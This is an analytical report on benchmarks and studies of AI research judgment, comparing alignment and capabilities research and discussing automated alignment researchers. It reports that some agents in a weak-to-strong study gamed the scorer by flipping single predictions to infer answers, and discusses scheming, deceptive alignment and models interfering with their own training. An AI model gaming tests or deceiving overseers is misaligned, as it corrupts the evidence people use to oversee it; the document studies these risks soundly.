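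On average, the agents reached about 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. The human level is the score the 2026 papers get when compared with one another, which is only 11% to 14% for ideas. In absolute terms, the agents matched about 2% of people's ideas. Because people also matched few of each other's ideas, it would be a mistake to use the 18% as a taste multiplier of 0.18.

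An agent's proposals can differ from a research community's for reasons other than poor taste. The human authors knew about models and results that appeared in 2026, while the agents' literature stopped at the end of 2025. Researchers also follow fashions, and a proposal that nobody else would have made may add more than one that many groups are already working on. The study's ratings show that matching more human ideas doesn't always mean better proposals. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025, matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers who didn't know the source gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

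Zhong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that proposals without a human counterpart are mostly weaker ideas and rarely overlooked opportunities. Their reviewers rated these proposals 46.6 for expected success, and those that matched a paper 54.2. This is decent evidence about the average, but the overall ratings were nearly the same (37.9 and 39.2), and nobody ran the experiments. The reviewers also guessed that a proposal came from an AI in 86% of reviews, which may have lowered their expectations.

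They locate the gap mainly in approaches and plans, since agents matched human papers much more often on problems. But human papers also match each other more often on problems, and Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level on every part. The higher match rate on problems is therefore weak evidence that problem selection is less of a bottleneck than people assume. None of the six models was among the strongest in late 2026, so the 18% is a poor guide to the agents that frontier labs use.

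### Choosing the next step in a real project

Most research decisions are smaller than the choice of a topic. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed such decisions from the saved code histories of 599 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A model sees the first few decisions in a project and proposes the next one. A second model then scores the proposal from 0 to 4 for similarity to what the researchers did.

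Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, scored 1.33 on average. Its score rose to 1.62 when it was given general lessons that another model had drawn from the histories of 19 other projects, but stayed at 1.33 when the lessons came from finished papers. Papers seem to leave out much of what a model could learn about making research decisions, so training on project histories might improve AI taste faster than past trends suggest. However, the test measures how well a model imitates researchers' decisions, including mistakes. The researchers later abandoned or replaced about 24% of the decisions in the dataset.

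Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a test of whether models could suggest better next steps than researchers. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher went off course before recovering, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

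Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor, these numbers don't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a share *w* of all decisions are like the first set and the rest are like the second. Mythos Preview would then win about

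0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

of the time. If a fifth of decisions are detours, that is 29%. The model would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours, which seems very unlikely.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful than either figure alone, because the moments and the judging method stayed the same. It suggests that this kind of taste improved noticeably in about five months. But the judge knew the researcher's step had led nowhere, so almost any other suggestion may have looked good.

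None of this shows that agents can set a research agenda, and labs apparently weren't asking them to in early 2026. Kanke cites METR's May 2026 risk assessment of agents inside four frontier labs, which found no evidence that any lab relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This finding concerns lab practice, and labs might keep these decisions for people even if agents could make them well. The assessment also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For a forecast that starts in early 2026, the finding still supports using human taste for problem selection and applying an AI multiplier only to the experiments that follow.

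### Which test to use for which term

| Test | Term it can inform | What the forecaster still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the better of two ideas (Wen, Mule) | Experimental taste, as a gain over random choice | The value of the losing idea, and human accuracy on the same pairs |
| Ranking candidates inside an agent (Foster) | Compute multiplier from better selection | A human reference |
| Ranking one's own proposals (Kanke) | Average value of an agent's experiments, and whether its ranking adds anything | Human proposals and rankings for the same papers |
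| Matching later papers (Zhong) | Problem selection, as weak evidence | A link between matching and value |
| Choosing the next step (Anthropic) | Direction of change in experimental taste | Results on a random sample of decisions |
| Labs' own practice (METR) | Who selects the problems | An assessment of current models |

These tests are better for checking a multiplier than for setting one. They also overlap with TasteVal. A TasteVal Researcher already decides which of its ideas to run, so multiplying its score by the 1.6 from Foster and colleagues would count selection twice. The 1.6 would make sense for an agent that currently picks ideas at random and will start using a ranker.

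To estimate how fast models are improving, a forecaster needs results from the same test on successive models. Even then, a rise in win rate from 51% to 64% doesn't correspond to any particular number of doublings of taste.

### Signs that a score is misleading

Hindsight leakage, where a model has trained on the outcomes or the judge already knows them, is the easiest problem to check for. One check is to compare models whose training ended before the outcomes appeared with models whose training ended later. In IdeaTaste, the two older models, which can't have seen the 2026 papers, reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer ones reached 14%. Leakage evidently didn't give the newer models a large advantage, though the models also differ in other ways.

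A judge that shares the model's biases is harder to spot. Kanke found that an agent's ranking agreed more with judges from the same company than with judges from other companies. Agents, judges and auditors all tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, so an agent could appear to choose well just because it and its auditors both rank safe experiments highly. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models in the study. Using a judge from another company helps, but it won't remove a bias that all the models share. Kanke also cites a study which found that language models lean strongly toward approval when judging the soundness of research proposals. Having people rate even a small sample would show whether the model judges are too generous.

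People can also misjudge ideas that read well but fail when tried. In earlier work by Chenglei Si and colleagues, which Kanke also summarizes, experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. In IdeaTaste, reviewers similarly scored DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but below them for feasibility and expected success. If ratings are the only evidence, a forecaster should lower the multiplier based on them, and lower it more in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, because bad ideas will survive longer there.

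## Measuring judgment in alignment research

Most tests so far take their problems from general machine learning, where an experiment usually shows which of two ideas was better. In alignment research, there is often no such result. Someone choosing between two ways to study deception in future models is partly guessing what those models will be like. Baig and colleagues therefore used researchers' preferences as the standard for TASTE, their benchmark of how well models judge safety research proposals.

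### How TASTE got its labels

The project started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which fellows spend four months on a safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have prompted these proposals, and the team added some of its own and kept 45. One question was how to anticipate attacks on a monitoring system that its designers never tested for. Opus 4.6 then drafted 80 proposals per question, and a mostly automated process selected three per question, for 135 in total.

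Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, judged the proposals in three steps:

1. Four researchers separately score the three proposals for a question and state their confidence as weak, medium or strong. This takes about 18 minutes per question. A score of 1 means a typical language-model idea, and 5 means an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair talks through its disagreements for about 12 minutes.
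3. Each researcher revises their scores and confidence.

Agreement is measured only between researchers from different pairs, so two people persuading each other can't raise it directly. Before the discussions, it was 53%, about what chance would give. Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by cause. Of these, 32% came from misread proposals, confusing text or unfamiliarity with earlier work, which a conversation can fix. Another 44% concerned how well a technique would work or how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty, and experienced people can disagree about those indefinitely.

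Discussion didn't help overall, with agreement at 49% afterwards. But among researchers who reported strong confidence, agreement was 68% after discussion, compared with 59% before. Discussion probably corrects some mistakes and also shows people how much they know about a question, so a "strong" rating is more informative afterwards. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, though, so the rise from 59% could be due to chance.

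For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They included each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, 74 of which compare proposals for different questions.

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in such a pair, so the team simulated a second opinion. Suppose the labeling researcher gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. The team would then draw one score for A and one for B, each from a researcher who had not discussed that proposal with the labeler. A higher score for A counts as agreement, and ties are excluded. The agreement rate was 77%, based on the 85 pairs with at least one untied comparison.

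The true figure could be higher or lower. Some people score more harshly than others, which adds noise when the two scores come from different people. The figure is 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, and about 70% on the 52 pairs that remain after leaving out the four most frequent proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with one person's taste.

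The 77% also applies only to pairs that someone found easy to separate. On an ordinary pair of these proposals, the researchers hardly agreed, so their judgments can't serve as a standard for scoring a model. The team's own choices were also unreliable. In December 2025 it picked the best two of 40 model-written proposals and entered them, unlabeled, in a real selection round for the Fellows Program. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

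### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest from July 2026. Each model saw every pair of proposals in both orders, with and without the questions that had prompted them, and the main score averages its answers. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | All 92 pairs | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
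|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | – | 82% | – |
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 61% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 65% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 61% | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5.0 | 51% | 52% | 59% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 43% | 22% | 56% |

With 92 pairs, each overall score is uncertain by roughly ±10 percentage points. Fable 5, at 60%, is narrowly above chance, and none of the other models can be distinguished from chance. Even the 60% is not very impressive, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance of at least one scoring that high. Better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that it improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

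The shortfall relative to people is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. On the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and people about 70%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Some of the errors come from a bias that has little to do with research, which is that models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly. They did this even though they and the researchers had the same instructions to judge each proposal on its merits, because all of the proposals answered the question well enough. The bias matters most when both proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only 31% of these pairs. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on them by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three more correct answers per model, since there were only 18 such pairs.

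On pairs from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% when it was shown the questions, which is close to the researchers' 76%. It scored 61% on the same pairs when the questions were hidden. A forecaster who treats 69% as the model's underlying judgment also assumes that a better prompt would remove the bias on the other pairs.

Many models are also sensitive to order. Swapping the two proposals changed the probability a model gave to the preferred one by an average of up to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of that change is inconsistency, because asking again in the same order also changes the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's probability changed by 24 points after a swap and 19 after a repeat, while Fable 5's changed by about 4 in both cases. Averaging over both orders cancels a constant preference for the first proposal, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended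 to score lower.

A further test suggests that models can detect more about a proposal than they use in judging it. When five leading models were asked which proposal was more novel, their answers correlated moderately with the researchers' overall preferences (0.36 to 0.51). But the models' own overall preferences had almost no relation to novelty. If the problem is how models weigh novelty, training might fix it fairly quickly.

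### One model on two tests

Opus 5.0 scored 51% on TASTE, no better than chance at predicting which safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On TasteVal, which tests capabilities research, the same model was roughly level with strong experts, with a compute multiplier of 1.29 relative to the best expert on each task (95% interval 0.69 to 2.33). This is what we would expect if taste in alignment research lagged behind taste in capabilities research.

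The contrast might also appear without any lag. TASTE compares a model with people's preferences, while TasteVal compares it with results. A model that disagrees with researchers could be wrong, or it could be right about how the project would turn out. TASTE can't show which, because nobody ran the projects. Removing the visible score also roughly halved Opus 5.0's multiplier on four TasteVal tasks. If that drop is real, unclear feedback can explain part of the contrast even without a change of field.

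The two tests also involve different kinds of work. In TASTE, a model reads two short proposals and chooses between them once, while in TasteVal it can try something, see that it fails and try something else. A result from Jaffe and Sherburn shows how much this difference could matter within capabilities research. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. As a baseline, they used the error from guessing that each score will equal the previous one. Models have closed only half the gap between that baseline and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it in October 2030. Yet the best models already match or beat experts over a whole run. Evidently, a model that is mediocre at one-off predictions can still do good research when it can learn from results.

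TasteVal and TASTE also differ less in field than they seem to, since TasteVal's tasks include aligning models against adversarial prompts. The 51% also depends on the instructions. In TASTE's main setup, a model predicts how a particular researcher scored the proposals. When Baig and colleagues instead asked Opus 5.0 which proposal it considered stronger, it scored 62%, slightly above Fable 5. This change helped some models and hurt others, so the 62% shouldn't replace the 51%, but a forecaster shouldn't rely heavily on either.

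### Alignment research scored by outcome

One can get closer to a fair comparison by looking at alignment problems where experiments do give a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

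(trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, and the student under test is right 70% of the time, the score is 0.5.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes a study in which two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for judging which of two chat replies is better. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The human score is a weak baseline because the people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, which let them practice on the test set. Some cheated, for example by flipping a single prediction and inferring the correct answer from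 whether the score rose. The team disqualified the hacks it detected.

The methods transferred unevenly. The best one scored 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse. In Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4, a method that had scored 0.78 on chat gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

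Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas may make up for a lack of taste. The study gives some support for this, at least where attempts take few resources and can be ranked by score. It also shows why judging proposals on paper is very different from testing them. In early development runs, the agents did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance than when they developed ideas as they went. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and the agents had already committed to them.

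A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, followed in August. Five Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each method had to train a small open-weight model in about 30 minutes on one GPU. Its score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

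These methods transferred better than those from April. On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in Petri audits, where another model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behavior over several turns. The winning methods probably made the models worse at following instructions, since scores for this fell on all ten failures, by around 10 points on half of them. The methods still passed the ability check because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

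For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, after up to eight hours of work each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This is weak evidence about taste, because the agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure and the people had about four. If every attempt, human or AI, were an independent draw from the same range of quality, the best of the 154 would be an agent's 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven failures about 82% of the time. The researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

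A second experiment comes closer to isolating the choice of direction. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs where the agents chose their own starting point. Both groups performed about equally well. This is decent evidence that agents don't need an experienced person to choose a starting point for this kind of problem. But the agents given human ideas could drop them after a fair try, which would shrink any difference between the groups. People had also already chosen the failures and the benchmarks for both groups.

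In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on improving an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for this same type of audit, so the difference in behavior may be larger than seven points. Anthropic notes that the study did not test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

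Neither study gives a taste multiplier, since neither held compute equal between agents and people. But they make it hard to argue from TASTE alone that agents are bad at alignment research in general, because the agents made a lot of progress where there was a good way to score the work.

### A study that would isolate the lag

The taste lag is the time by which AI taste in alignment research trails AI taste in capabilities research. To measure it, a study would have to vary only the research field. TasteVal's setup would be a good starting point.

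The tasks could come in matched pairs. For example, a researcher could fine-tune a small model to solve more math problems in one task, and to stop making claims that its source doesn't support in the other. Each task would have one version with a visible score and one with only a description of the goal. The same models and the same experts would work under all four conditions, and the experts would need experience in both fields. No expert should do both versions of a task, because they would remember what worked. Unlike TasteVal's experts, they would also work without the score in the versions that hide it from the models.

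Suppose the study found these compute multipliers for a model (the numbers are made up):

| | Visible score | Withheld score |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Alignment research | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Here the model's efficiency relative to experts is the same in both fields when the score is visible, but without a visible score it is half as high in alignment research as in capabilities research. If the multiplier for alignment research with a visible score were 0.65, the model would be half as efficient in alignment research with or without a visible score, and missing feedback wouldn't explain the gap.

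Converting a gap between the two fields' multipliers into a lag requires results from successive models, because the lag depends on how fast the multipliers grow. A twofold gap is a lag of three months if both multipliers double every three months, but 14 months if they double every 14 months, as TasteVal's did before December 2025. If the multiplier for alignment research grows more slowly than the other, the lag gets longer with time.

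Someone still has to compute the hidden score, and for alignment tasks it should be hard to do well on by accident. Using unseen benchmarks, audits and larger models, as in the August study, would be reasonable. This approach doesn't cover problems for which nobody can build even a hidden score, so for those it would help to know whether researchers' preferences predict results at all. To find out, the same models and experts could choose between pairs of short proposals in each field before anyone tests them. Much of the alignment material may already exist, because Chen and colleagues had their agents write up all 1,601 methods before seeing the results.

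The main obstacle is the number of tasks. With eight tasks, TasteVal's interval for Opus 5.0 spans more than a factor of three. If a study used eight tasks in each field and had similar noise, only a gap between the fields of about 2.4-fold or more would be statistically significant. For a 1.5-fold gap to be significant, the study would need about 36 tasks per field. With two experts for each version of each task, that would require 288 expert runs and cost about $2.6 million at TasteVal's average of $9,123 per run. Testing only models would be far cheaper and could still show whether their taste improves more slowly in alignment research, but not how far it is from the experts' level in either field.

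## Whether judgment in alignment research will lag

Nobody has run a matched study of this kind, so a forecaster has to estimate the taste lag mostly from arguments. Most of these arguments start from the observation that capabilities researchers usually find out whether an idea worked, while alignment researchers often don't. This happens for several reasons, which affect some kinds of alignment research much more than others.

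### Carlsmith's comparison with other sciences

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares alignment with other fields by asking how people can tell whether a piece of research is good. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three cases:

- "Number-go-up" research has a clear metric, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text.
- Normal science, such as biology, has experiments. People still have to interpret the results, but new data keep correcting them.
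- Conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, has neither experiments nor proofs to settle a question when people need the answer. They can only think about it and argue.

Capabilities research has a lot of number-go-up work and some normal science, while alignment research includes both of these and conceptual work. A team that trains a model to flatter its users less is doing number-go-up work, because it can count how often the model still flatters them. A team that trains a model on insecure code and finds that it misbehaves elsewhere is doing normal science. Deciding what dangers a future system might pose is mostly conceptual. Carlsmith expects the normal science in alignment to be about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology. He worries more about the conceptual work, because people have a poor record of settling disputes in fields like philosophy and politics.

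He isn't sure that the conceptual part will be harder to automate in practice. Models are already decent at philosophy, and commenting on an argument doesn't require waiting for an experiment. He also thinks automated researchers could first do a huge amount of empirical work on evaluation methods. For example, they could test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use an AI to reproduce recent string theory results that the AI has never seen. A method that passed would be a good candidate for evaluating alignment arguments that people can't judge unaided.

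One reply is that normal science also depends on conceptual judgment. Suppose two tests of a model's honesty disagree because one of them measures whether the model knows the answer. Repeating the tests won't reveal this, so someone has to think of it. Carlsmith's categories allow for such cases because they depend on how people check an idea, not on how hard it was to think of. Relativity, for example, was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions.

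The reply does show that ordinary experimental work is harder to automate than it looks. That applies to capabilities research too, so it supports slower automation in general more than a lag in alignment research. Omissions are a harder problem. If an AI reports a flaw in a paper, a researcher can check it, but if the AI reports no flaws, the researcher doesn't know what it missed. A lab that asks an AI for a better network design also never learns about the designs the AI failed to think of, but it can at least measure the one it gets.

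### Weaker feedback

Developers can use feedback in training, to reward a model for good choices, and labs can use it for selection, by trying many ideas and keeping the best. Selection makes up for a lot of bad taste. If one idea in ten works, a lab that tries 20 and can score the results has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, while a lab that can't score them and has to pick one of the 20 at random has a 10% chance.

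The best reply is that a lot of alignment research does produce scores, and agents have done very well on that research. In the August study of ten alignment failures, agents beat the best one-shot ideas from experienced researchers in every case where the two were compared. The TasteVal experiment with withheld scores also suggested that losing feedback hurts performance outside alignment. Judgment in alignment research would therefore lag only if more of the work were unscored than in other research, or if it were harder to turn into a score.

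The scored studies also hint at what could go wrong without a score. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents explored narrowly, but their scores kept rising, so this did little visible harm. In the earlier weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues found that nine agents improved much faster when each began with a different research direction. Without different starting directions, they soon converged on a few ideas. A lab with a score can notice that this convergence is slowing progress and intervene, but a lab without one could easily mistake the agents' agreement for evidence that they had found the right approach.

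Chen and colleagues also expect scores to take more time and compute to obtain. Quick tests let their agents try hundreds of ideas, but harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. They conclude that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. To compensate, they suggest training models to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, a direct attempt to improve experimental taste.

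### Outcomes nobody can safely observe

A lab can often fix weak feedback with more money or time. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, says these aren't enough when the most informative test of an idea is also the most dangerous, as it often is. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading.

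Griffin's example from capabilities is an AI trained to make money. A developer could have it maximize a virtual trading account, then a real one, then the value of a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk grows gradually, and even a reckless company would probably get several tries. Research is similar. An idea for improving AI is hard to judge, but eventually it either raises benchmark scores or doesn't.

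For the alignment of superintelligence, the direct test is to deploy the system and see whether it turns against people. If it does, there may be no second try. That leaves indirect tests on weaker systems, and research that looks good on those may not be good. (Griffin thinks rare rewards, another reason a task can be hard to learn, affect the two fields more equally.)

A commenter on Griffin's note replies that AI progress has been fast but continuous. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can learn from small failures along the way. Griffin agrees that this is a crux, along with how much we can learn about superhuman models from experiments on today's. Continuity helps less if the small steps come so quickly that researchers have no time to learn from one before the next.

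*AI Safety Isn’t So Unique*, an essay on LessWrong, offers a different reply. It points out that no field can train an AI on the outcomes that ultimately matter. A developer can't wait for a clinical trial before each training update, or for the next frontier model before rewarding an idea about training. Every automated researcher will therefore have to learn from proxies, such as technical correctness or follow-up work, and the essay argues that there is no reason to expect these to be harder to judge in alignment.

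This seems right about training, but it underrates the feedback that comes later. When a drug that looked promising in the lab fails in a trial, medical researchers learn that their proxy was bad and can choose a better one. Alignment researchers get that kind of correction for current models but not for the ones that worry them most. So this mechanism may cause a small lag at first and a larger one as models become less like any that people have safely observed.

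### Tasks that people judge badly

Bad feedback can be worse than none. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise: nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like, but people recognize one. On others, human judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, think alignment depends on several tasks of that sort:

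- judging what a test on a current model implies about a much more capable one;
- combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions;
- steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing.

The last of these is problem selection. If people misjudge it in a consistent way, training an AI on their ratings teaches it their mistakes. More ratings won't correct these mistakes, because the raters don't notice them. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, which does not exist, so an AI trained on their opinions would have proposed well-designed experiments to study it.

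Physics recovered because experiments contradicted the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on such a correction. They give the same reason as Griffin, that a developer might deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the error.

A taste multiplier compares AI with people, so it doesn't fall if human alignment researchers have the same flaws and are equally misled. Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers will find AI errors harder to catch than human ones. Models learn to produce work that people approve of. They also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. One example is naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Future work may also rely on arguments that people can't follow.

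How far this mechanism reaches depends on how well good judgment generalizes from tasks that people can grade. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, is fairly positive about current methods. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he thinks reinforcement learning works well beyond strictly verifiable tasks. The paper responds to similar evidence by saying that models do well at tasks like writing because people are good judges of writing. Success at those tasks is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the judges are wrong. Even if models agreed perfectly with the researchers Baig and colleagues recruited, that wouldn't settle the question, because those researchers could be wrong too.

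### Choosing the question

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck is choosing the right thing to study, which a lab could fail to do even with excellent feedback on every experiment. He divides alignment research into carrying out specified work, open-ended technical work, formalization (turning a vague worry into a precise question) and strategic judgment. In March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all of the specified work within 6 to 12 months. He expected about a twofold improvement in formalization from using AI to brainstorm, and no large change within 18 months.

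Deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only to avoid correction, is hard to test for because someone first has to define it precisely enough to be confident that the test measures the right thing. An AI can propose 20 definitions in a minute, but a researcher still has to pick the one that captures the original worry. Africa reports that in three of the five research agendas he looked at, the researchers explicitly said they hadn't found the right precise questions. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin, so his forecast rests on researchers' impressions. He allows that AI might be able to exercise taste through search, in which case its taste could improve suddenly.

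*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* replies that capabilities researchers also have to choose what to measure, since improvement on a metric isn't enough if it's the wrong metric. The essay mentions Llama 4, a Meta model associated with a strong showing on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard that didn't reflect its general usefulness, and a version of ChatGPT that became sycophantic. Picking a good metric takes the same sort of judgment as picking a good definition of deception.

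*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental support for this. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, one on personas and one on TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The original authors graded the results like conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards.

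The agents' own AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems as the human authors, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This looks like a general failure of research judgment. Two papers are a tiny sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work, and models have improved since August. Still, the results make it less likely that the weakness is specific to alignment.

They don't rule out a lag, though. A capabilities lab can leave vague questions to human researchers and make a lot of progress on measurable ones. The same is true in alignment only if the measurable questions are enough, which is among the most disputed questions in the field.

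### Whether taste transfers

If research taste is mostly one general skill, AI will apply what it learns in capabilities research to alignment, and any lag will be short. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* takes roughly this view. It suggests that developers can use areas with good feedback to train habits such as checking one's work, making predictions and questioning assumptions, and that these habits will carry over to alignment.

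One objection to the AI Futures Model is that research taste comes from experiments and goes out of date. This objection also affects how much taste carries over, because it treats taste as a stock. If a field adds *g* units of useful lessons and loses a fraction *d* of its stock each year, the stock settles at *g*/*d*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that capabilities research adds 10 units of lessons a year, alignment research adds 4, and both fields lose half their stock each year. The stocks settle at 20 and 8, so alignment has 40% as much as capabilities. If half of each field's new lessons also apply in the other, the stocks settle at 24 and 18, and alignment has 75% as much. But if alignment lessons expire faster, at 75% a year, alignment's stock falls to 12, half that of capabilities. Transfer and depreciation matter about as much as the number of experiments. At a loss of 50% a year,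 an eighth of what a model learns from reading the literature is still useful after three years.

Judgment may both develop faster and go out of date faster in alignment research than in capabilities research. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less compute, so agents can gain experience quickly. But a new model can make old lessons obsolete all at once. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to interfere with its own training. Every result that assumed models couldn't do this would become unreliable.

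Skill at designing experiments probably transfers from capabilities research to alignment research better than skill at choosing problems. Repeating a run with a new random seed is good practice in both fields, but knowing which parts of training are worth improving helps much less in deciding which future dangers are worth studying.

### Commercial incentives

Developers have strong reasons to make AI good at tasks that are hard to grade quickly and reliably, such as designing products, planning business strategy and looking for cures. Carlsmith and *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* both predict that methods developed for such tasks will also help alignment research.

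Carlsmith also explains why this is only limited reassurance. During an intelligence explosion, a company might put nearly all its effort into automating capabilities research and get to biology late, leaving little time for alignment. It might also train AI on measurable tasks until it is so capable that its skill carries over to everything else, by which point the AI may be dangerous. And a bad judgment in capabilities research usually wastes a training run, while one in a safety assessment could do far more damage. Commercial incentives are therefore a better reason to expect that AI will eventually acquire good judgment in alignment than that it will do so as early as in capabilities.

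### A forecast by research area

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, tries to quantify these differences. It predicts the order in which AI will speed up different areas of AI research tenfold, with most capabilities areas coming first. Its author rated five safety and five capabilities areas on seven factors, using a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 means easiest to speed up. The forecast combines these ratings with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, weighting the human ratings 5 to the models' 3.

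The overall score is a weighted average. Feedback quality and freedom from compute limits each have a weight of 2.5. Reliance on routine work instead of insight has a weight of 1.5, short tasks 1, commercial incentives 0.5, low risk of scheming (AI secretly working against its developers) 0.4, and available data 0.2.

| Area | Field | Feedback | Routine work | Freedom from compute limits | Overall | Feedback and routine work only |
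|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.0 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Dangerous capability tests | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
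| AI control (limiting harm from misaligned AI) | Safety | 4.4 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
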